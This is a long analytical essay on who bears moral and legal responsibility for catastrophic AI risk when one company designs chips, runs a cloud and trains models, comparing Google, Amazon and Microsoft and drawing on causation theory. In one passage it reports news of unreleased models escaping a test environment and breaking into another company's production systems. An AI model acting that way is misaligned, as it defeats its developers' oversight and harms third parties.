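# Responsibility for AI Risk When One Company Designs the Chips, Runs the Cloud and Trains the Model

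## The AI supply chain and the question of who answers for its risks

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that design chips, run data centres, gather data, train models and deploy them. In a fragmented chain, separate companies carry out these stages under contracts with each other. An integrated firm designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains models itself. Google does all three, including training the Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft have moved in the same direction. Integrated firms raise a question for moral philosophy and law. When a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time) endangers a great many people, who answers for the danger, and does the answer depend on how many companies helped make it?

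### From chip to user

Researchers divide the AI supply chain into layers in slightly different ways. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT or Claude, that other developers can adapt to many tasks. For questions of responsibility, it helps to split hardware into chip design and chip manufacturing, because the company that designs a chip rarely makes it.

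Chip designers such as Nvidia decide how a processor does its arithmetic, how much memory it has and how fast thousands of processors can exchange results. A contractor, usually TSMC in Taiwan, then manufactures the chip with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The cloud companies also use outside manufacturers for their custom chips, so even the most integrated firm depends on another company's factories.

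The cloud layer turns chips into usable computing. Its largest companies, the hyperscalers, install, power and cool huge numbers of processors, and provide computing time for training and running models. This layer matters so much because a developer training a frontier model has to rent or own a very large cluster. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier AI that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while 40,000 of them running without a pause would need about a month.

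Training gives the model its abilities. The developer chooses the data, often with help from labelling companies such as Scale AI, runs the computation, adjusts the model so that it refuses some requests, and tests it for dangerous skills. At the deployment stage, a company adapts the model to some purpose and offers it to users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best what they want the system for, and therefore how a failure would harm them, but may not know about defects that people earlier in the chain have already found. On this account, nobody in the chain has complete knowledge of the system.

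However, a model can cause harm before it is deployed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects news reports from July 2026 that describe unreleased OpenAI models escaping a test environment and breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had chosen to misuse the models. In a case like that, the supply chain ends with the developer, and the only other companies that might share responsibility are its suppliers.

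It is often hard to tell how much each supplier of models or datasets contributed to a finished model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the mixing of AI components to a blended soup, because one cannot easily identify the ingredients from the finished model, and quite different ones might have produced the same behaviour. The paper does not analyse computing, which is arguably a different sort of ingredient. Two clusters of chips running the same training code on the same data should produce models with much the same abilities. A chip designer or cloud company therefore affects whether and how soon a model exists much more than what the model is like.

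Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 companies producing AI in 32 economies. Cen and colleagues, who included organisations of every kind, found about 9,700. But these counts overstate how dispersed the industry is. Cen and colleagues counted 740 companies in the part of the network that concerns chips and computing, yet the documented relationships were as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares of them. The corresponding figure for data was 38. Both figures are rough, because they are based on the number of business ties rather than the money involved, and the search for ties began from 36 model developers. They are consistent with BIS (2026), which reports that the largest AI companies, particularly the American and Chinese ones, are expanding into several layers of the supply chain as they grow. In one respect this is a return to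 older practice. Hopkins and colleagues note that early machine learning happened almost entirely in-house, with one organisation collecting the data, choosing the model and training it.

### Catastrophic risk, and why imposing it can be wrong

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Many AI safety researchers use the phrase to mean much larger events, up to human extinction.

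A company can do wrong without hurting anyone. Suppose it releases a model that has one chance in ten thousand of killing a hundred thousand people. Most likely nothing happens, but the expected toll is still ten deaths, and the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it and may gain little from it. Most of us think a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has wronged the other people on the road in much the same way. Some philosophers disagree, saying that taking a risk that turns out harmless reveals a fault in the risk-taker but wrongs no one else. Imposing risk can't be wrong in itself, since everybody does it, even by driving sober or lighting a stove. Whether it is wrong seems to depend on how large the risk is, what precautions the risk-taker skipped, and whether the people exposed could reasonably accept it as part of a practice that also benefits them.

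The California law also imposes duties before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The duties apply to whoever trains a frontier model or starts to train one, so companies that only design chips or rent out computing are not covered. To decide whether a developer is "large", however, the law adds the revenue of every affiliate under common control to the developer's own.

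### Causing, helping and answering for

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it. The factory that made the chips and the power station are both causally responsible, in part, for everything a model does, but hardly anyone would blame the power station. Moral responsibility requires more. On most accounts, it requires some combination of knowledge and control, meaning that the agent knew or should have known what it was contributing to, and could have acted otherwise.

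A court may be unable to determine even what caused a harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user then does harm with it. Under existing legal doctrine, the victim would find it very hard to prove how much each of them contributed.

Blame for what has happened is also different from duties about what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) calls these backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm or stop it recurring, and it may fall on whoever is most capable of acting, whether or not they were at fault. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and Klyman (2025) name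 four responses to harms from AI supply chains, and one could ask for any of them without first agreeing on who is to blame. With catastrophic risks, prevention surely matters most, because no later finding of fault could make up for the loss. But the two kinds of responsibility are connected, since a company that ignores a duty to prevent a harm is a natural target for blame once it happens.

Finally, a person may do a wrong or help somebody else do it, a distinction lawyers draw between the principal and the accomplice. How bad it is to help depends on what the helper knew, how much the help mattered and how easily the wrongdoer could have got it elsewhere. A shopkeeper does nothing wrong by selling a crowbar to a stranger, unless he has heard that the stranger plans a burglary. In either case he may offer the intermediary excuse, that he bears less responsibility, or none, because another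 party made the harmful choice. The excuse draws on a common view that a free and informed decision by someone else weakens the link between an act and a later harm. It applies only when the helper and the wrongdoer are different parties.

### Can a company be responsible?

This discussion assumes that companies can know, choose and deserve blame. The philosopher Peter French argued that they can, because of how they are organised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, a group can bear responsibility when it has procedures for choosing a course of action rationally, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those of the wider community, and defined roles that give individuals certain powers. Unlike a crowd at a bus stop, an AI company with a board, a safety policy and a release committee has all three.

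Christian List and Philip Pettit reached a similar conclusion in 2011. They consider a group an agent if it has goals and representations of the world, and can process and act on both. Pettit's best-known argument that such a group is more than its members starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. For example, a committee of three might have a rule to release a model only if the danger tests came out clean and the safeguards are sound.

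| Member | Tests clean? | Safeguards sound? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two questions and applies its rule to the results, it releases a model that two of its three members would have held back. The decision comes from the procedure and cannot be inferred from what most members thought about releasing the model. Pettit takes that as a reason to attribute the judgment to the group itself.

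Some philosophers still doubt that companies can be moral agents. Jan Narveson held that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, since only they have moral agency, and others have objected that groups have no consciousness. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, traces a core argument for corporate agency to the fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each part. Roughly, a team can lose a match although no single player loses it, but this doesn't show that the team is something beyond its players. Velasquez also thinks that a company's intentions are only "as-if" intentions, a convenient way of talking. A more moderate sceptic can grant that a small committee is an agent and still doubt that a company with a hundred thousand employees is one, when nearly all of them had no part in the decision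 and never heard of it.

Much of the dispute is about control. List and Pettit say that a group's control over its actions is no more mysterious than a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article objects that anyone who wants to blame a group must explain what its control consists in. Some philosophers now argue that a company has control if it can recognise reasons and respond to them, whether or not it has a mind. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, takes the middle position that companies can produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities that would make them proper targets of angry blame.

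The dispute over whether companies are moral agents bears on integration. If they are, a merger of a chip designer with a model developer leaves one agent where there were two. If they aren't, the number of companies can matter only by affecting what particular people know, have authority over and decide to do.

### Two opposed claims about integration

One view is that an integrated firm has fewer other parties to blame. In a fragmented chain, every company can claim to be only an intermediary. The chip designer sold a general-purpose product, the cloud company rented out machines, the developer published a usage policy and the deployer trusted the developer's tests. When one company designs the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model, most of these excuses disappear, because the "other party" that made the dangerous choice is the same company. Only the chip manufacturer and the users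 remain outside it. The integrated firm can also fix faults that separate companies cannot. Hopkins and colleagues describe how control disperses along a chain, to the point where a downstream company may be unable to undo an upstream change by altering its own component. When one organisation controls all the components, its teams can deal with the fault internally. A defender of this view would add that the power to fix a problem brings a duty to fix it.

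The opposing view is that integration only moves the boundaries of firms, so it should not change anyone's moral responsibility. If a chip designer and a model developer merge, the same engineers still send the same chips to the same building, where the same people train the same model. The risk is unchanged, and nobody has done, known or intended anything new apart from signing the merger. Having one owner does not make the causes of harm easier to find either. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* attributes the difficulty partly to the model itself, because when a health chatbot gives dangerous advice, no specific parameter or configuration decision accounts for it. That would be true even if one company had built everything. The many-hands problem, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people each contributed a part, can also arise inside a single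 company.

One objection to the merger story is that it overlooks the board's new powers after the merger. The board can order the chip team to stop supplying the training team and demand test results that a supplier would have had to ask for, and not using these powers is a choice. But a large supplier may already have had such powers by contract, in which case the powers seem to matter rather than the ownership. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. According to the same work, European Union law also attaches duties to what a company does, so a business that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system counts as its provider, regardless of who built the original.

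So the disagreement is partly empirical, about whether common ownership changes what people in these companies know, what they can stop and what they choose to do. There is some evidence that corporate form changes how outsiders assign blame. The sociologists Knight and Goldstein (2026) argue that complex and fragmented corporate structures let companies escape part of the reputational damage from misconduct, because audiences cannot tell who did what. Those who think integration removes excuses will take this as a sign that fragmentation provides them, while those who think it only moves boundaries can answer that the audiences' confusion didn't change who was responsible.

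## What Google, Amazon and Microsoft own at each layer

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each own only part of the supply chain. They differ in how much of their AI work depends on their own hardware and in how close their own models are to the frontier. The table shows where each company stood in December 2026. "Inference" means running a trained model to answer requests.

| Layer | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
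|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | TPUs: Ironwood in service; 8t, 8i, 8tx and 8i Max announced | Trainium3 in service; Trainium3SR in preview; Trainium4 to follow | Maia 200 in service; Maia 300 announced |
| Main use of the chips | Training and inference | Training and inference | Inference |
| Chip manufacture | Outside contractors | Outside contractors | Outside contractors |
| High-bandwidth memory | Outside suppliers | Outside suppliers | Outside suppliers |
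| Cloud | Google Cloud | Amazon Web Services | Azure |
| Own models | Gemini 4 | Nova, Ergo | MAI |
| Deployment | Search, Gemini, Gemini Enterprise | Bedrock, Kiro | Microsoft's own products, which also use OpenAI's models |

The table omits Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, because owning part of a separately governed lab gives a company less control than training the model itself.

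### The three companies' chips and models

Google designed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) more than ten years ago to handle its own voice recognition and translation. Vahdat (2026), Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs now train and serve the company's Gemini models. The newest of these is Gemini 4. By April 2026, most of Google's cloud AI infrastructure ran on TPUs, according to Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026).

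Google's eighth generation of TPUs has four versions. TPU 8t is for large training runs, and TPU 8i is for inference and the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. TPU 8i Max doubles the 8i's computing power and on-chip memory for work with very long inputs. TPU 8tx is for governments and regulated companies that run models on sensitive data. Google links 9,600 of the 8t chips into a "superpod" with a peak speed of 121 exaflops, or 1.21 × 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, one superpod would pass the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53 in less than ten days, though a real training run would be slower. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four versions as "coming soon". The newest TPU on general sale was the seventh-generation Ironwood, so Google may not have trained Gemini 4 on the eighth generation.

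Amazon's chips come from Annapurna, its in-house chip group. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon moved this group out of Amazon Web Services, its cloud division, and put it under Peter DeSantis, who answers directly to Amazon's chief executive. DeSantis also oversees Amazon's foundation models (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). One executive can therefore set priorities for the chip and model teams together, while the cloud division has a different head. Amazon's main chip is currently Trainium3, which does more inference per dollar than Nvidia's GB300, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026).

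Amazon kept the weights of its earlier Nova models private, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. On 1 December 2026 it introduced Ergo, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 55 billion of them for each token, or small piece of text.

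Ergo is close to the frontier on a few tests and well behind on most. In Amazon's (2026) results, it scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a public coding test, one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it scored 20.5% on Amazon's own test of very long tasks, against Fable's 72.6%, and 21.3% on a set of scientific tasks, against Fable's 70.2%. Ergo's open weights also limit what Amazon gains from integration, because people who have copies can run the model on any cloud, and Amazon can't withdraw those copies or correct their faults.

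Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026 and already uses it in production. Maia 300 followed in October. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft built the new chip for inference and expects the Maia series to become its main source of inference capacity over time. Maia is therefore not yet Microsoft's main source of inference capacity, and the company presumably trains its own models on chips it buys.

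Those models are called MAI. For their map of the AI industry, Cen and colleagues collected an April 2026 report on one of them, an image generator that Microsoft presented as cheaper and faster. An image generator is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. Microsoft's products also rely on OpenAI's models under a multi-year partnership, so Microsoft may not have trained the most capable models in its products.

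### Designing chips and models for each other

A chip takes years to design, while model developers may change their methods within months, so chip designers have to guess what future models will need. Vahdat wrote in *Our eighth generation TPUs* (April 2026) that Google had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier, and that it designed the 8t and 8i with Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. An independent chip designer has to make the same guesses from whatever its customers are willing to reveal.

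When a language model writes a long answer, it stores a record of the text so far, the "KV cache", and reads it for every new token. Google sized the memory inside the 8i to suit the caches of large reasoning models, so that the processor would wait less often for data from elsewhere. Many current models are also "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Those parts may be on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. Google doubled the bandwidth between 8i chips and rearranged the wiring to more than halve the maximum number of steps between any two of them. For training, it based its network bandwidth targets on the needs of models with a trillion parameters.

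But these features would help other companies' models too. Reasoning models in general have large caches, and other models besides Gemini use a mixture of experts. Google also offers the same chips to outside developers and supports PyTorch and other software they already use. DeepMind contributes early knowledge of how its own models are likely to change, but the finished chip does not depend on Gemini.

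Google may go further by building part of Gemini's design into a server chip, informally called "Frozen v2", according to The Information, a technology news site that cites two people with direct knowledge of the project. The project is unfinished, and Google has not confirmed the report. Understanding what the chip would do requires distinguishing a model's architecture from its weights. The architecture specifies which calculations the model performs and in what order. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that the model uses in those calculations, and they largely determine what it can do and which requests it refuses.

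A TPU runs whatever model its user loads, so many details of the computation have to be determined while it runs. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* explains that Frozen v2 would build some of these details into the transistors, reducing the steps and data movement needed for each query. Engineers on the project expect it to produce six to ten times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs, with deployment in 2028 at the earliest. Google could still load new weights, but the chip would be useful only while new versions of Gemini kept the same architecture.

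An earlier proposal, led by Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, would have put the weights into the silicon as well. Google reportedly set it aside because each chip would have worked with only one version of Gemini and would soon have been out of date. Also, if testers had found that the model gave dangerous help, Google could not have corrected it by retraining, as it could with Frozen v2, and would have had to filter the model's answers or take the chips out of service.

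A small model can be built entirely into a chip. In February 2026, the Toronto start-up Taalas launched a chip with an 8-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 permanently wired in. But Google has reportedly not decided how much of Gemini's architecture to fix in its chip, and a spokesperson told The Information that not every project reaches production. According to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*, Google probably won't sell the chip to outsiders, because it would work only with Gemini's design. If Google builds it, the chip's designers will know which family of models it is for, which designers of general-purpose processors usually don't know.

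There is less evidence that Amazon's chip and model designers work so closely together. The company says it designed its Ergo model together with Trainium3SR (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Trainium3SR pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps data in fast memory on the processor. On this hardware, Ergo produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 on Amazon's standard service. Because the hardware is for inference, its speed doesn't show which chips Amazon used to train Ergo. DeSantis also plans to adapt other models to Trainium3SR, including some from Amazon's partners.

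Xie and colleagues consider Ergo's architecture very conservative, with no innovations more recent than January 2025. But one unusual choice looks like it was made to suit the hardware. At one step where most open models use a more complex function, Ergo replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest. This saves a calculation, and the zeros let a chip skip some work. But this could help on almost any processor, so it is weak evidence that Ergo is especially suited to Trainium.

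There is even less evidence for Microsoft. Maia 300 compresses numbers into narrower formats and keeps data near the circuits that use it. Microsoft's engineers say the narrower formats will support larger models and longer inputs, which would help an OpenAI model as much as an MAI model.

### What they still buy and rent

None of the three manufactures leading-edge chips. TSMC makes the computing parts of Maia 300 with its latest two-nanometre process. According to another unconfirmed report from The Information, relayed in Reuters' *Google in talks with Samsung to make part of next-gen chip*, TSMC will also make the main computing part of a future TPU, and Samsung may make a component that connects the processor to its memory. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. Packaging means joining the separate pieces of silicon into a working unit. Google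 also gets a good deal of help designing its chips, according to The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*.

The factories in turn depend on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones, and no hyperscaler owns anything comparable. In 2025 ASML bought about 11% of Mistral, a French lab that develops AI models, and gained an advisory role in its strategy.

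Google, Amazon and Microsoft each design the small, fast memory inside their processors, but most of the capacity is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit beside the processor. Three outside firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Google's TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of memory on the processor and 288 gigabytes in the stacks, 750 times as much. One TPU 8t superpod needs two petabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A shortage could therefore delay Google's training runs even though it designs its own TPUs.

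Even Google's own servers contain other companies' processors. An AI chip needs a host, a general-purpose processor that feeds it data. In April, Vahdat emphasized that the 8t and 8i use Google's own Axion hosts, and attributed gains in energy efficiency to "owning the full stack". But Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that Google returned to an outside supplier, AMD, for the 8tx's host.

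Google rents computing from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* takes the terms from a filing with the US securities regulator. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, for the use of some 110,000 Nvidia processors and related equipment. A Google Cloud spokesperson called the deal "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for AI agents at work. On 28 November Musk wrote that Google wanted to rent more. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions about this, according to *Musk Says Google is Interested in Renting More Computing Capacity From SpaceX* (2026), so only the original contract is certain.

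Google rents some of the machines behind its AI products from SpaceX, so it does not control all of them. SpaceX has also been a competitor since it acquired Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, and Google owns about 5% of it. The stated purpose of the rental deal is to serve customers, and the deal does not show that Google depends on SpaceX to train Gemini.

The exact number of Nvidia chips the three still buy is harder to establish. The SpaceX contract shows that Google uses them on a large scale, although it rents the chips under that contract. Cen and colleagues identify Amazon's relationship with Nvidia as one of the most persistent in their data and classify it as a supply relationship. Microsoft plans for its own inference chips to become its main source only "over time", so it must have another source now, and Nvidia is the obvious one. All three, then, still depend on Nvidia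 to some extent, and the evidence suggests that Google depends on it least.

### Their place in the wider industry

Cen and colleagues give a broader picture of who depends on whom. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google for each one's partnerships, investments and similar deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, which produced more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and company blog posts. A language model read every document twice and listed each pair of related organisations, along with the type of relationship, its direction and its layer of the supply chain. For most of their analyses, Cen and colleagues dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, which reduced the number of organisations from about 9,700 to 4,520.

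They then measured how central each organisation is. The simplest measure counts its ties. A second, betweenness, reflects how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. These are the leading companies and Amazon, which comes sixth:

| Company | All main ties | Supply ties only | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 426 | 0.163 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 275 | 0.120 |
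| Microsoft | 1,031 | 331 | 0.115 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 311 | 0.086 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 236 | 0.071 |
| Amazon | 522 | 198 | 0.040 |

Google leads on all of these, but other companies lead on other measures. OpenAI has the highest PageRank, a score that gives more weight to ties with organisations that are themselves well connected. Nvidia supplies or otherwise feeds into the most organisations, either directly or through one intermediary. When Cen and colleagues ranked suppliers by how far upstream they are, TSMC came first, which fits the companies' dependence on outside manufacturing.

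Centrality reflects a company's ties to other organisations, not how integrated it is, and a more integrated company can even be less central. Before counting ties, Cen and colleagues merged names such as DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini into a single Google. This makes sense for a study of relationships between organisations, but it removes the supply of TPUs to the Gemini team, which is the tie that makes Google integrated. A company that made everything for itself and sold nothing would have no ties at all. Google's lead in centrality therefore reflects its many dealings with outsiders. Similarly, Amazon ranks as the second most upstream supplier of models, behind Together AI, presumably because its cloud distributes other developers' models as well as its own.

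The dataset has other weaknesses. The searches were in English, from one location in San Francisco, and could not reach private contracts or many paywalled articles. About 80% of the ties, counted month by month, appear in only one document. Some documents also conflict. In February 2026, one report described a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another put the coming deal at roughly $20 billion. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every respect, four could not be verified and one had the wrong status. This is reassuring about the ties in the dataset, but the check cannot show how many ties are missing.

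The paper's evidence that the industry is becoming more concentrated is also mixed. The share of ties belonging to the best-connected tenth of companies has risen since late 2023. But the paper reports that the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same overall concentration has risen too, which normally means concentration is falling.

### How integrated each company is

Google is the most integrated of the three. It designs chips for both training and inference, has run most of its cloud AI work on them, and uses them to train and serve its own frontier model. Its chip designers also work with its model developers years before a chip is ready. It depends on outside companies most for manufacturing and memory, where Amazon and Microsoft are at least as dependent. The SpaceX contract somewhat weakens Google's integration, though in deployment rather than training.

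Amazon comes second. It has a strong chip programme and a very large cloud, but its own models are the weakest of the three layers. Its frontier model team has existed for less than a year, and Ergo trails the best models on most tests. On reporting lines alone, Amazon might come first, since one executive is in charge of both chips and models.

Microsoft comes third because its Maia chips are for inference and do not yet provide most of its capacity even for that. Its own MAI models matter less to its position in AI than OpenAI's models do. Microsoft is closer to Amazon than either is to Google, and it could catch up with Amazon if it began training a leading model on its own chips.

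## How common ownership shortens the path from supplier to harm

Google designs the chips on which it trains Gemini, while Nvidia designs chips on which other companies train their models. If a Gemini model and a model trained on Nvidia chips contributed to equally bad catastrophes, many people would feel that Google's chip designers were closer to the harm than Nvidia's, even if the two teams had done much the same work. The feeling is about causal distance, which depends on the choices of other agents, the time and the uncertainty between an act and a harm. The argument that common ownership reduces this distance has four premises:

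1. When another agent's free and informed choice comes between an act and a harm, whoever did the earlier act is less responsible for the harm, or not responsible at all.
2. In a fragmented chain, a lab's decision to train and release a dangerous model is a choice of this kind, and it comes between the chip supplier and the harm.
3. In an integrated firm, the supplier makes that decision itself.
4. An integrated supplier also knows more about the model, has more control over it and builds its chips for it.

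The conclusion is that an integrated supplier is more responsible for the harm than a separate company that supplied the same chips. The first three premises, all about whose choice it was, together support this conclusion. The claim about knowledge, control and purpose would support it even if intervening choices made no difference to responsibility.

### Does someone else's choice relieve the supplier?

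The idea that common ownership shortens the path from supplier to harm owes most to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the Oxford legal philosophers who wrote *Causation in the Law* (1959). Almost any event has countless necessary conditions, and people call very few of them causes. A house fire needs oxygen, but we blame the dropped cigarette. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two principles in Hart and Honoré's account of how people choose. People look for something abnormal, such as a short circuit, or for a free and deliberate human act. A later human act breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm if it is "free, deliberate and informed" and the person doing it means to exploit the situation the earlier person created. Summers argues that psychological experiments support both principles as a description of how people judge causes, though this doesn't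 show that people should judge this way.

In *Kennedy (No 2)*, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) examines, a dealer gave a man a syringe of heroin, and the man injected himself and died. The British House of Lords, relying on Hart and Honoré, held that the dealer had not caused the death. Hardly anyone would have doubted that he caused it if he had given the injection himself. By this reasoning, a separate chip company is like the dealer who only supplied the syringe, while an integrated firm, which trains the model on its own chips, is like a dealer who also gave the injection.

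Honoré later defended the principle in *Causation in the Law* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought people need a limited set of outcomes to call their own. Otherwise, a student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible. Without such a limit, Nvidia would share the credit for every drug that researchers discover using its processors and the blame for every fraud committed with them.

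He also reported two criticisms. One is that the principle is too vague to settle hard cases. The other, which seems more serious here, is that a good explanation may be a poor guide to responsibility. We might explain a disaster by the lab's decision because the decision was striking and the chips were ordinary, but it doesn't follow that the supplier was right to sell them.

Some lawyers prefer a risk theory, on which people are responsible for the types of harm that their conduct made more likely. In Honoré's example, someone wrongly blocks a path, so that walkers have to go along a canal. If a walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a stranger pushes her in, the answer depends on whether being pushed is a different risk from falling, which the theory doesn't settle. But if it is wrong to supply a reckless lab with chips, it is surely wrong because the lab might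 build something catastrophic. The catastrophe is then the type of harm the supplier risked, and the lab's choice does little or nothing to reduce the supplier's responsibility. On the risk theory, therefore, integration only removes an excuse that was already weak.

American law has moved some way in this direction. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, criticise the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential statement of American law, for treating people who carelessly enable someone else's wrong just like people who carelessly injure someone directly. Most people probably agree that the two differ. Still, the premise seems safer as a presumption that another person's free choice usually reduces an earlier person's responsibility but does not always remove it.

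### Is the lab's choice of the right kind?

Hart and Honoré had in mind someone who exploits a situation to bring about the outcome, but a lab that trains a frontier model wants revenue, discoveries or a lead over its rivals, and hopes that nobody gets hurt. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts treat a later human act as breaking the causal chain only if the later person acts without coercion, independently of any motive the first person supplied, and with great culpability. That usually means intending the harm and sometimes recklessness, but negligence is not enough.

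This has an odd consequence for chip suppliers. A supplier might be relieved of responsibility if the lab it supplies ignores alarming test results, but not if the lab tests its model conscientiously and makes an honest mistake. So the supplier has a better excuse the worse its customer behaves, at least until it knows what the customer is like. When the lab's mistake is honest, the supplier can have another defence, that selling chips to a careful lab was not wrong in the first place. But that defence does not depend on intervening choices, and an integrated firm that took the same care could use it too.

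MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* also sets out two exceptions that Hart and Honoré made. People remain responsible if they give others a reason to act, for instance by bribing or persuading them. They also remain responsible if they provide an opportunity for harm that others are known to exploit, like a driver who leaves a car unlocked where thieves are common. An ordinary sale of chips gives the lab no reason to train a dangerous model. Whether it provides such an opportunity is less clear, because catastrophes, unlike car thefts, are rare. But Hart and Honoré allowed that an "appreciable risk" of harmful intervention could be enough, and a supplier that reads the labs' own warnings about their models might have trouble denying that such a risk exists.

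The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the formula. He argued, in a view that *Novus Actus and Beyond* takes up, that the more predictable a later act is, the less it weakens the link between the earlier act and the harm, even if the later act is entirely voluntary. When a lab orders tens of thousands of AI processors for a single cluster, its supplier can be nearly certain that the lab will train a very large model. The supplier has less reason to expect the lab to release a model after tests have shown that it can help to make a pathogen. So on Feinberg's account, the decision to train weakens the supplier's link to the harm only a little, while the decision to release weakens it more.

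Feinberg also considered how strongly the first person pushed the second to act. In *Wallace*, a recent English case, a woman threw acid over a former lover, who after many months of constant pain asked Belgian doctors for euthanasia. His request was as free and informed as such a request can be. The jury did not convict the attacker of murder, but *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that she was causally responsible for his death because she had given him an overwhelming reason to seek it. Chip suppliers put nobody under that kind of pressure, since labs already want to train models when they approach a supplier.

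Much of what a lab does wrong is omission, such as failing to test a model properly or shut it down in time. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, discusses the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester's view that a failure to prevent a harm can be one of its causes but can never relieve anyone else of responsibility for causing it. Suppose a man is stabbed and taken to a doctor who is his enemy, and who lets him die of an infection that antibiotics would have cured. For Simester, the attacker still caused the death despite the doctor's inaction. Stark is not persuaded that this rule holds in general, and would keep the usual two steps, in which a court asks whether the death depended on the stabbing and then whether anything later should relieve the attacker. If Simester is right, a supplier that was wrong to sell to a lab could argue that the lab's release of the model relieved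 it of responsibility, but not that the lab's failure to test the model did.

For these reasons, a separate supplier's excuse holds less consistently than the argument assumes. It is fairly good when the lab was reckless and the supplier had no reason to suspect it.

### Colleagues' choices

If companies are agents, an integrated firm can't point to anyone else's decision to release the model.

The company probably can't use the excuse that other people's choices stand between its work and any harm, but most of its engineers still can. An engineer who lays out circuits for a TPU has no more say over the release of Gemini than an Nvidia engineer has over the release of GPT. Hart and Honoré's formula only covers a second person who is "not acting in concert" with the first, but it can still apply to colleagues, because a shared plan to build fast hardware is not a shared plan to release an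 unsafe model.

Someone who doubts that companies are moral agents can't accept even that much about the company. The law can hold a company liable without settling this doubt. Honoré points out that employers answer for their employees' wrongs because the law makes them bear that risk, whether or not they caused the harm themselves. This vicarious liability can fall on an employer who did nothing wrong, so establishing whom a victim can sue doesn't establish who is to blame.

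### What the supplier can know

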